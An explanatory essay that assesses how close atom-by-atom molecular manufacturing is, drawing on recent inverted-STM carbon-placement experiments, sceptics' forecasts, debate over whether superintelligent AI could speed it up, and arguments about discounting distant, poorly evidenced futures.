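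Friction is a problem because small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so a machine with many sliding parts might waste most of its energy as heat. Drexler designed bearings in which the atoms of the two surfaces don't line up, so that the bumps on one can't settle into the hollows of the other. A Dutch team found experimental support for this in 2004, when they slid a flake of graphite over graphite and friction almost vanished once the flake was rotated so that the atoms no longer lined up. Nobody knows whether friction would stay that low in a machine with millions of moving parts.

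Jones also pointed out that the surface of a very small diamond crystal tends to rearrange itself into graphite, which would make a machine part useless. The usual proposed solution is to cap the surface with hydrogen. Adamantane, a hydrogen-capped cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, can melt at about 270 °C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. Capping works for a finished part, but an unfinished part needs bare sites where the next atoms can attach, and those sites are the most likely to rearrange.

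### The problem of the unknown tip

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moves atoms with microscopes. In letters exchanged with Chris Phoenix, a supporter of molecular manufacturing, in 2004 and 2005, he objected that the calculations left out what happens in a laboratory. Experimenters usually don't know which atoms are at the end of a microscope's tip, though a theorist can specify every one. The tip can also gain or lose atoms whenever it touches the surface, which changes the tool for the next attempt.

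Moriarty thought the idea was worth testing, and in 2008 he won British public funding to try mechanosynthesis. His group later published a study of how much images of a silicon surface depend on the state of the microscope's tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) still described controlling the atoms of both tip and sample as a longstanding challenge.

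Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, carried out something like this in 2006. It concluded that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would eventually achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theoretical models with experiments.

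That was a fair verdict on the evidence at the time. Drexler said in 2003 that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny. But Jones (2011) wrote in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that other scientists had mostly not examined the details of Drexler's technical work. If Jones was right, the lack of a refutation was only weak evidence that the analysis was correct.

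### Turning the microscope upside down

The research then largely disappeared from public view. The small group working on diamond mechanosynthesis published its last paper in 2011 and then filed patent applications, according to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post on the blog Somewhereville by one of the people involved. Many of these researchers now work with CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, a subsidiary of a company that prints banknotes. CBN Nano began publishing experiments in August 2025.

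Its method inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally a sharp metal tip moves over a flat sample, and a voltage makes electrons jump across the gap between them. The current depends very strongly on the distance, so it can be used to map the surface. In the company's version, the probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon tens of nanometres across, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the sample below. Each molecule produces an image of the probe, and the experimenters build their structures on the probe.

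This deals with most of Moriarty's problem. Every molecule has the same known structure, and the experimenters can tell which molecules are standing upright from the images those molecules produce. If a molecule is used up or damaged, they move to the next. They can clean the probe by heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes, and have done this at least a dozen times with the same probe.

The molecule is a rigid cage like adamantane, with a germanium atom in place of one of the carbons. Three flexible legs bond to the silicon below. Two carbon atoms are attached to the germanium at the top, and an iodine atom caps them. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end. Barrera and colleagues checked this step with ultraviolet light, which breaks bonds between carbon and iodine, and saw the same changes in the images.

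They first used the molecule to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. According to their calculations, the hydrogen would release about 2 electronvolts of energy by moving from the silicon to the carbon, but it faces a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts when the two sides are too far apart. That is thousands of times more than heat supplies at 4 K, the temperature of the experiment. Pushing the two sides together shrinks the barrier until it disappears, so the atom can move without heat.

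### Placing carbon

Adding atoms is harder, and Drexler's machines would mostly have to do that. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reported adding atoms with the same molecule at 4 K.

The researchers started with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen, which keeps it from reacting. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, leaving two reactive sites. They removed the iodine from a molecule some distance away, lined the molecule up with the midpoint between the sites and set the voltage to zero. Then they brought the molecule and the surface together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, backing off to take an image after each step, until something changed.

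In the simulation, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the two silicon atoms as the tool moves in. As the tool pulls away, the bond between the germanium and the other carbon breaks. The two carbons stand briefly on the surface, then tip over, and the free carbon bonds to the second silicon atom.

They then made a chain of four carbon atoms by repeating the procedure with a new molecule aimed at the carbon already in place. The table gives the results for a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

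| Step | Successes | Yield (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Place one two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) |
| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) |

They also placed nine two-carbon units, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. In nine of the 24 failures in the table, the molecule pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon, possibly because it bends sideways, which is again a problem of stiffness. Eleven failures left one-off features that nobody has explained.

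A tunnelling microscope doesn't identify elements, so the experimenters had to infer what they had made. They had several kinds of evidence for the two-carbon unit. The images the molecule produced changed as they expected once it lost its carbon. The new feature matched a simulated image and didn't match known defects or other arrangements of the same atoms. The company had also made the same structure by a different method, stripping hydrogen from acetylene and ethylene on silicon, though that work was still unpublished.

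The case for the four-carbon chain is weaker. Nobody had reported this structure before, so Cowie and colleagues had nothing independent to compare it with. The simulated image also contains a detail that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution. In its favour, the proposed arrangement has a much lower energy than the alternatives they calculated.

### How far to trust a company's preprint

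All of this comes from one company that hopes to sell the technology. The Canadian government helped pay for the work, and the co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted molecular manufacturing for decades. Cowie and colleagues posted the study as a preprint on 26 May and offer the supplementary information only on request. A 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, listed the company's two 2025 preprints as submitted for peer review. No journal version of the carbon study and no replication by another laboratory was known by the summer. Replication would be difficult because it requires a custom-built microscope and molecules that few chemists have made.

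There are still some reasons to believe the results. The company reports exact counts of its failures, and the yields are high but not suspiciously perfect. Its next preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), also reports a much less flattering result. On bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it tore out a silicon atom.

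They then shortened the molecule's legs and replaced its germanium with carbon, which holds the two end atoms more tightly. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. (Even with 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could be as low as about 96%.) The data behind these figures are not public either, because the company treats them as intellectual property.

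### Which objections survive

If the results hold up, Smalley was wrong about sticky fingers and wrong that precise chemistry of this kind needs a liquid. The molecule released its carbon in a vacuum more than nine times in ten. Once the experimenters had lined it up, they moved it only straight in and straight out. The atoms made the remaining movements without being steered because each stage released energy, roughly as Drexler had predicted.

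Drexler's advice to change the conditions when a reaction goes wrong also worked. The same molecule succeeded 54% of the time on bare silicon and 93% on a prepared site. But the experimenters had to find this out by trying. Of the two bonds that could break, the one that usually does was calculated to be slightly stronger. Simple comparisons of bond strength are therefore a poor guide to what a tool will do, though a simulation of the whole movement did predict the right product.

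Smalley's list has grown but is still short. The company has removed hydrogen, removed silicon and added carbon in pairs, all on one kind of silicon surface. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle proposed a set of nine molecular tools that they calculated could build diamond. Nobody has built even a small block of diamond this way, which would be much harder than making a row of carbon chains on silicon.

Jones's objections have held up better than Smalley's. At 4 K even a soft, protein-like arm strays by only about 0.02 nanometres, as little as Drexler's stiff arm at room temperature. The carbon experiments therefore couldn't show whether an arm can be stiff enough to work at room temperature. They also took place in a cold vacuum, and Jones said that needing such conditions would make the technology unimportant. Removing silicon at 77 K was a step towards room temperature, which is nearly four times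 as high.

Blue and colleagues provide some support for his worry about unstable surfaces. When they removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms moved and paired up on their own. Single gaps kept switching between shapes at 4 K. A designer could allow for such changes if a simulation predicted them, but they would make it harder to build something atom by atom from a drawing. The experiments have no bearing on friction, because nothing in them slides or turns at the molecular scale.

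The error rates are also far too high for what Drexler proposes. All four steps in the table would succeed in a row about 70% of the time. If each step succeeded 93% of the time, a structure of a hundred units would come out perfect about once in a thousand attempts, unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues did remove one misplaced silicon atom, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

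Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article for people interested in preserving bodies for future repair, points out that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, error correction and automation. The carbon experiments are good evidence that the basic operation is physically possible, which many chemists doubted, but much weaker evidence that anyone will build a factory that uses it within a century. A factory would need all three, and the microscope, which people steer from one bond to the next, would also have to become vastly faster.

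## How far laboratories are from a molecular factory

In the study by Cowie and colleagues, 327 of 351 attempts to place carbon atoms succeeded. Each success added two atoms, for a total of 654, which together weigh about 10⁻²⁰ grams. The table lists what a molecular factory would need beyond single placements.

| Requirement | What experimenters had shown by the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three-dimensional structures | Surface patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms, chains of four carbons, and pits made by removing about ten silicon atoms |
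| Reusable tools | None; each placement uses up one molecule |
| Error correction | Removal of a misplaced silicon atom |
| Room-temperature operation | Carbon placement at 4 K and silicon removal at 77 K |
| Parallel machines | None; one microscope performs one step at a time |
| Feedstock | Molecules that chemists make and spread on a surface beforehand |
| Power | The microscope's own motors and voltages |
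| Self-copying | None |

Three-dimensional building has begun. The experimenters lengthened a chain by bonding new carbon to carbon already in place, and a solid block would need a great many such bonds. But both ends of the finished chain are bonded to silicon, so it is more like a low bridge than the first layer of a block, and Cowie and colleagues still treat three-dimensional carbon structures as a future aim. The pairs they placed stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 K, which leaves plenty of time to add to them.

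Reusable tools are further off. Barrera and colleagues describe a molecule as "spent" after a single reaction, which is workable for nine placements but impractical for billions. Freitas and Merkle designed their set of nine tools to address this problem. They calculated in 2008 that the tools could recharge and rebuild one another from four simple chemicals, including methane and acetylene, but no laboratory has reported doing this.

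Power is probably the smallest of the problems. If every placement wasted 5 electronvolts, roughly the energy needed to break the bond between the molecule and its carbon, a milligram of product would need about 20 joules. A kilogram would need 5.6 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an oven uses in three hours. Delivering that energy to trillions of separate arms would be much harder than generating it.

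### Speed and mistakes

A milligram of carbon, the weight of a few grains of sand, contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of atoms. One tip placing one pair a second would need about 8 × 10¹¹ years, almost sixty times the age of the universe. Finishing in a day would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ tips, which is 48 doublings from a single tip.

| Pairs placed per second by each tip | Time for one tip to place a milligram | Tips needed to finish in a day | Doublings from one tip |
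|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 billion years | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 48 |
| 1,000 | 800 million years | 3 × 10¹¹ | 38 |
| 1,000,000 (Drexler's figure) | 800,000 years | 3 × 10⁸ | 28 |

Even one pair a second is far beyond what people can do now. In 1989 two IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. It took 22 hours, according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, or about 38 minutes per atom. The Canadian experiments are also slow, because the researchers stop to take an image after every small step towards the surface.

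Engineers can make some tips by ordinary means, and IBM once built an experimental memory with more than a thousand of them on one chip. A thousand tips, each placing a pair of atoms a second, would still need 800 million years to build a milligram. This is why the original proposals relied heavily on self-copying. Suppose a machine of ten million atoms could copy itself, two atoms at a time. At one pair a second, each copy would take 58 days, and 48 doublings would take less than eight years.

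But a machine can copy itself only if it makes very few mistakes. At the present success rate of 93% per step, a sequence of a hundred steps succeeds only 0.07% of the time, and the ten-million-atom machine needs five million steps. For an even chance of a perfect copy, the failure rate per step has to be about 0.69 divided by the number of steps, or one in seven million.

Even showing that a tool was reliable enough would take a long time. The silicon-removing molecule that Blue and colleagues designed has the best record so far, but its 163 successes in a row are far too few. Ruling out a failure rate worse than one in seven million would take more than twenty million attempts without a failure, or about eight months of continuous work at one attempt a second.

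A factory would not need perfect chemistry if it could find and repair its errors. If each repair, like each placement, worked 93% of the time, and failures were independent, five rounds of checking and repair after each placement would be enough to reach an error rate of one in seven million. Another method is to build small blocks, test them and throw away the bad ones. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 90% of blocks built in 100 steps would be perfect. At 93%, the factory would discard about 1,400 blocks for every good one.

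Both methods work only if the machine can detect a mistake and somebody knows how to undo it, which is hard while nearly half of the failures in the carbon study are still unexplained. On bare silicon, where the experimenters had less control over the result, they could aim for a particular arrangement for only about five consecutive steps.

### The dates that passed

People who expected molecular factories early in this century were wrong. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that Drexler's ballpark estimate, as of 1995, was 2015 (quoted in titotal, 2023, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*). Yudkowsky thought progress had probably sped up since then and guessed 2010 at the latest. Kurzweil's date for advanced nanotechnology, around 2025, has also passed.

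The most detailed schedule came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s. It had four stages:

1. Build working prototypes of diamond mechanosynthesis.
2. Use them to assemble complex molecules under programmed control.
3. Run many such processes at once.
4. Build a factory that can make many products, including another factory.

The group expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. As of late 2026, nobody has completed even the first stage as the plan describes it, because the carbon experiments took place on silicon instead of diamond. The 2030 date now looks out of reach unless something very unusual happens.

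The collaboration never got the money it wanted, so its missed dates are better evidence about the forecasters than about the difficulty of the task. The American government's nanotechnology programme has received up to about $45 billion since 2001, but little of it went to mechanosynthesis. The essay on nanotechnology in the 2000s argues that the field succeeded through chemistry, with products such as the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and that atom-by-atom building was the wrong picture of it. That is a fair account of what people have sold so far, but it is weaker evidence about what they could build, because hardly anyone was paying for atom-by-atom work.

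### A sceptic's verdict, less than three years later

titotal is a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, and the 2023 article is a good test of informed scepticism because it made definite claims shortly before the carbon result. It described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead". At the current pace, titotal guessed, a factory of Drexler's kind would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all.

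The case was reasonable. Every publication on the collaboration's list seemed to be theoretical, and only one experimental team, led by Moriarty, had joined. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, an experimenter can usually restore it by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The group moved to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch by pressing on it.

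titotal also looked closely at one of the collaboration's simulations, in which a tool held two carbon atoms by a pair of germanium atoms and tried to leave them on diamond. Pulling the tool away could either leave the carbon behind or tear it off again, and tearing it off took less energy. The carbon came away with the tool in four out of five runs. A later simulation had the same tool succeeding every time, which titotal found very hard to believe. There was a further problem if many tools worked close together, because two tools that met could fuse, and a tool could also steal hydrogen from its neighbour.

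In May 2026, two years and eight months after the article, a company team that included Freitas and Merkle reported placing carbon from a germanium-based molecule in more than 90% of attempts. If the report is right, titotal was wrong to infer from a lack of publications that the research was dead, because the work had continued in private. The result also weakens the general suspicion that such tools would usually pull their carbon off again. It doesn't validate the earlier simulation, which used a different molecule and surface.

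titotal's 60-year guess for a factory still holds, because most of the difficulties titotal listed came after the first placement, such as placing the next pair, and the one after that, without getting the tool stuck. If the guess included ten years for placing carbon reliably, doing it in under three would bring the date forward by about seven years, or more if it suggests that the later steps will also be quicker than expected. Moriarty's comment in the article that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip needs little revision. Nobody has tested titotal's guess that a working factory, if one is possible, would not be made of diamond-like material.

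The article was also more careful than its best-known phrase suggests. It said that a new technique might revive the research, and its 60-year minimum assumed that research continued at its 2023 pace. That minimum runs to 2083, 25 years before Aaronson's deadline, so a person could accept the sceptic's minimum and still think a molecular factory fairly likely within the century.

### Starting from biology

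Drexler's first proposal, in a 1981 paper, was to design proteins that act as simple machines and use those, rather than microscopes, to build better ones. Living cells already do things that microscopes can't. A ribosome assembles proteins at room temperature from molecules that drift past it, and a bacterium can copy itself in about twenty minutes.

Researchers have made real progress in this direction. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, short strands of DNA fold one long strand into a chosen shape. The strands find their places by drifting in water, so a single drop can hold hundreds of billions of finished copies. Researchers have used the method to make boxes and flasks, and one team made a DNA device that attacked tumours in mice. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group built an assembly line in which a walking DNA molecule collected gold particles from a row of stations.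 In 2018 a Munich team reported a DNA arm that swings when an electric field changes.

Protein design has advanced even faster, largely because of AI. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Biological machines are good at joining large pieces that bind selectively to each other, but they have trouble pressing one reactive atom onto one site, which the microscope does well. Rothemund's origami provides attachment points about 6 nanometres apart, some forty times the length of a carbon bond. A protein-like arm at room temperature also strays by more than a bond length. titotal doubts that a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and asks how it would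 keep two tools from sticking together.

A designer could give up on stiffness altogether, but Muireall, a commenter on the article, points out that each step would then succeed only some of the time, parts would have to drift into place, and the system would need a set of other machines for repair and recycling. It would end up much like a cell. Such a system could still transform medicine, perhaps with devices that people would call nanobots, but it is unlikely to make spacecraft or computers. No DNA or protein machine is known to have built a stiff solid by placing its atoms one at a time.

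### Whether superintelligence would shorten the way

Yudkowsky's scenarios combine the two routes: a superintelligence designs proteins, orders them from a laboratory, and uses them to build a crude factory, which then builds a better one. titotal wrote the article partly in reply to this idea. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the pace of human research hardly mattered, and that the question was whether a million superintelligences could do the job in a few years.

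| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is physically possible | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Something self-copying and more impressive than existing life is possible in some material | 95% | Over 95% |
| A million superintelligences would build a very powerful factory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not (no figure) |

Kokotajlo and titotal agree less on the second claim than their estimates make it appear, because they interpreted it differently. Kokotajlo meant something that was dramatically better than ordinary life and that people could program to make many different things. titotal meant only something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had no idea how much more impressive it could be. Kokotajlo also gave only about a 5% chance of the powerful factory being made of diamond-like material, because a merely adequate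 material would probably be easier to find than the best one. He said he had made up his 50% estimate and that, as far as he could tell, titotal was doing the same.

Kokotajlo thought progress would be limited by either experiments or the computing power for simulations, while titotal thought the limit would be experiments. Neither expected a shortage of clever ideas. If the AIs relied on people to run a laboratory, titotal argued, they would have to work at a human pace, and people would probably need more than a few years to build a laboratory that ran without them. Kokotajlo replied that people could just carry out the AIs' instructions, and that superintelligences with the support of a cooperative country might build an automated laboratory in a year or two.

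Simulation can't fully replace experiments because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few particles. Chemists use approximations instead. The computing time for a common one grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so making a system ten times as large multiplies the time by a thousand. With a more accurate one, the time grows as the seventh power, and the same increase in size multiplies it by ten million. AI can learn shortcuts, as AlphaFold did, but AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that people had already measured, and nobody has a comparable collection of mechanosynthetic reactions.

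The Canadian experiments support both sides. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds, 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, were too close for Blue and colleagues to predict what the germanium molecule would do on bare silicon, so they had to test it in the laboratory, which is the bottleneck titotal describes. But they arrived at their silicon-removing molecule by reasoning that replacing the germanium atom with carbon would raise the first figure to 5.49, and this saved a great many experiments.

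How much time AI could save depends on how many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Suppose a factory would take 3,000 rounds of experiments, one after another. At one round a week, they would take 58 years, close to titotal's guess. An automated laboratory that completed one a day would need eight years, and one that completed one an hour would need about four months. Better ideas could also reduce the number of rounds. But some rounds would include building a new microscope or synthesising a new molecule, and more thinking can't make a day-long chemical reaction finish in an hour.

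titotal also disputed the premise. Kokotajlo expected a million superintelligences to exist by 2030, because anyone who could run one could probably run many copies. titotal called this a wild claim and doubted that so many would cooperate. Kokotajlo then asked whether titotal would accept the conclusion if the premise were true, and the exchange ended without an answer.

### Putting numbers on it

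Few people have published a probability for molecular nanotechnology. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites the researcher Ben Snodin, who guessed in 2022 that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. His definition includes softer machines than Drexler's, as long as they can make a wide range of excellent products cheaply and quickly.

More than half of Snodin's figure depends on AI. He gave 1–2% to the technology arriving by 2040 without transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) coming first. He gave about 3% to its arriving after such AI, which he got by multiplying three guesses:

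- a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at all
- a 40% chance that it would then follow by 2040.

Many forecasters would now use a much higher first number. Replacing 16% with 60% and leaving the others alone turns the 3% into 12%.

Snodin also guessed that if the technology is feasible, there is a 50% chance that it will exist by about 2110, almost exactly Aaronson's deadline. If the chance that it is feasible is also 50%, the overall chance by then is about 25%. Snodin's range for feasibility, 20% to 70%, gives an overall chance of 10% to 35%. He warned that all these numbers were unstable, and he chose them before anyone had reported placing carbon, but they are consistent with Aaronson's claim that molecular nanotechnology is less likely than not this century.

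A forecast over that long a period is largely a forecast about AI. Suppose the chance of a molecular factory by 2108 is 50% if superintelligence arrives in time to help, and 10% otherwise. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving in time should then give the factory an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1). Someone who thinks that chance is 80% should give the factory 42%. These two people can know the same chemistry and still differ this much because they disagree about superintelligence.

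Superintelligence could make a molecular factory much more likely, but it doesn't need one, since AI already runs on chips made in ordinary factories. 80,000 Hours adds that any process able to automate scientific research would itself transform the world, so work done now to prepare for molecular nanotechnology might no longer be relevant by the time such a process produced the technology.

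## Reasons to give distant and poorly evidenced futures less weight

People who doubt that work done now will still matter when a technology arrives often say that they discount the future. That phrase covers four separate judgements. A person may care less about a benefit because it comes later. They may think that nobody will be there to enjoy it, or that today's preparations will be irrelevant by then. They may also distrust the estimate of the benefit because so little evidence supports it. A person can accept any one of these judgements and reject the rest, and some of them are much weaker if the technology is ten years away instead of a hundred.

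### Caring less about what comes later

Economists compare costs and benefits in different years with a formula that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which wellbeing counts for less just because it comes later. The variable g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for somebody twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

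The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, for a discount rate of 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, for a rate of 5.5%. Suppose climate change will do $1 million of damage a hundred years from now. Preventing that damage is worth spending up to about $249,000 today at Stern's rate, and up to about $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

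Nordhaus chose his numbers so that the formula matched the return investors actually earn. If ordinary investments return 5.5%, a government that funds a project returning 1.4% leaves its descendants poorer than if it had made ordinary investments instead. Stern thought markets mostly reflect how people treat their own money during their own lives, which is poor evidence of what they owe to people who aren't born yet.

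Only about a third of the gap between the two rates comes from δ, and the rest comes from ηg, which applies to money and not to lives. If superintelligence made everyone a hundred times richer, an extra dollar would be worth very little to people living afterwards, but being alive would be worth as much to them as before. So only δ matters when the question is whether people will survive. Over a century, a benefit keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's δ and 22% at Nordhaus's.

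The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that nobody should discount wellbeing for time alone. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs a billion deaths 500 years from now. They asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Parfit had already compared time with space in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. People far away are often harder to help, but nobody proposes to care about them a little less for every mile. He thought people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, such as uncertainty, and should discount for that reason directly, because it doesn't always grow with time at a steady rate.

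Discounting also affects people alive now because, as Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out, generations overlap. If a policy uses a pure time preference of 3% and generations are 25 years apart, it gives the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's.

A low discount rate has its own awkward consequence. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly. Suppose people trade spending at 20 against spending at 70 at a market interest rate of 5%, and a government respects that choice but discounts the future at only 4%. To be consistent, it has to value a dollar for today's 20-year-olds about 1.6 times as highly as a dollar for today's 70-year-olds.

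Most moral philosophers who have considered the question think δ should be zero. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that they have neglected partiality. If parents may put their own children first, perhaps a generation may give some priority to itself and those close to it. Partiality is a reasonable reason to help contemporaries first, but a much weaker justification for harming strangers. Building a dangerous technology is closer to harming people than to failing to help them.

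Pure time preference therefore gives little support to Aaronson's claim about priorities. Even someone who accepts Nordhaus's δ must count a billion deaths a century from now as equal to about 220 million today.

### The chance that nobody is there to benefit

Stern thought pure time preference, which discounts benefits merely because they come later, should be zero. He added 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity dies out before a benefit arrives. This hazard rate is a good reason to discount, because a benefit has no value if nobody is alive to receive it.

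Stern's figure implies a 10% chance of extinction within a century. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney collects other estimates. The median answer in a 2008 survey of 19 people at a workshop on catastrophic risks was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows of, by the astronomer Martin Rees, gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving a century, or a risk of about 0.7% a year. Even that risk would only halve the weight of a benefit a century away.

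Uncertainty about the hazard makes the very distant future count for more than the average rate suggests. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% a year or 0.01% a year. The average is about 0.5%, and at a steady 0.5% humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand years. But that chance is about 90% at the lower rate and almost zero at the higher one, so the overall chance is about 45%. Over long periods, nearly all of the overall chance of survival comes from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

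A hazard rate also isn't a reason to give less weight to work that reduces the hazard. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is part of the reason to doubt that anybody will be alive in 2108, that risk makes preventing one more valuable.

### The chance of preparing for the wrong thing

One of Aaronson's reasons in *The Singularity Is Far* was that a distant goal may prove to be the wrong one. He couldn't name a discovery that would make uploading a mind look foolish, but he thought this mattered less the further ahead one looked. He applied the same doubt to quantum computers, his own field. He also asked whether any forecast of the twenty-first century written before 1950 doesn't now seem mostly quaint.

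One can treat this as another yearly discount. If today's work loses 5% of its remaining relevance each year, half is gone in about 14 years, and only 0.6% is left after a century. At 2% a year, 13% is left after a century. Nobody has measured the true rate, and it surely differs between kinds of work.

In a comment under Aaronson's post, for example, Mitchell Porter praised Yudkowsky for moving towards exactly stated problems. The aim was to make the first "seed AI", a program that rewrites itself from below human intelligence to above it, act on the moral standards implicit in human nature. Porter thought that if people and machines both worked by maximising a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), researchers could perhaps state the whole task precisely straight away. Companies instead built powerful AI by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, and these networks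 contain no such formula for anyone to edit. A technical plan that relied on one would have lost much of its use within eighteen years, but the broader question of how to make sure a very capable machine does what people want has become more pressing.

There is still a good case for starting early. Tarsney observes that money spent 500 years from now on reducing risk can't prevent any disaster that happens before then. He also expects the first efforts on a neglected problem to achieve more than later ones. Training researchers and setting up institutions also take decades.

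These advantages have to be large to outweigh a discount of 5% a year. Work done ten years before a technology arrives keeps 60% of its relevance, while work done a century before keeps about 0.6%, so the earlier work has to be about a hundred times as productive to be worth as much. A detailed design for a safe molecular factory is unlikely to meet that standard. Founding a field of research might, because later researchers can keep its ideas up to date.

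### Estimates with little evidence behind them

Suppose someone calculates, mostly from guesses, that a dollar spent on preventing an AI catastrophe does a thousand times as much good as a dollar spent on a typical charity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that nobody should take such a result at face value, even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high.

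He compared a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would rightly trust the older one more. A beer-rating website he mentions adds ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. The new restaurant would score 3.97 by that method, and the old one 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky proposed a more general version. Start with a prior, meaning what you would expect before seeing the estimate, with mean m and standard deviation s. (The standard deviation measures spread; in a bell-shaped, or normal, distribution, about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) If the estimate is x and its error has a standard deviation of e, then

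adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

The prior and the estimate each count in proportion to their precision. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics.

Suppose ordinary charity has a mean value of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate for AI work is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is 1.001 ÷ 1.000001, or about 1.001, so the estimate raises the expected value by about 0.1 per cent. An estimate of 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000,000 would raise it by even less.

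That result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. In a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a true value of 1,000 is so improbable that almost any measurement error is a better explanation for an estimate that high. A prior with a heavier tail makes extreme values more likely. For example, it could assign a 99.9% chance that the project is of the ordinary kind and a 0.1% chance that its value is 1,000, which makes its expected value about 2 before any estimate.

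| Standard deviation of the error in an estimate of 1,000 | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 1.01 | 205 |
| 100 | 1.1 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.9 | about 1,000 |

Under both priors, a very vague estimate has little effect on the conclusion. The results differ once the evidence is fairly good. The last row shows the problem with the normal prior, since it would be unreasonable to measure 1,000 to within about 1% and still conclude that the answer was 11.

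The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but said that the right prior for extreme claims is neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a scale of multiples). Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the spread of the prior matters. He assumed that an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating a parasitic disease came from the best 5% of such charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by only a factor of ten.

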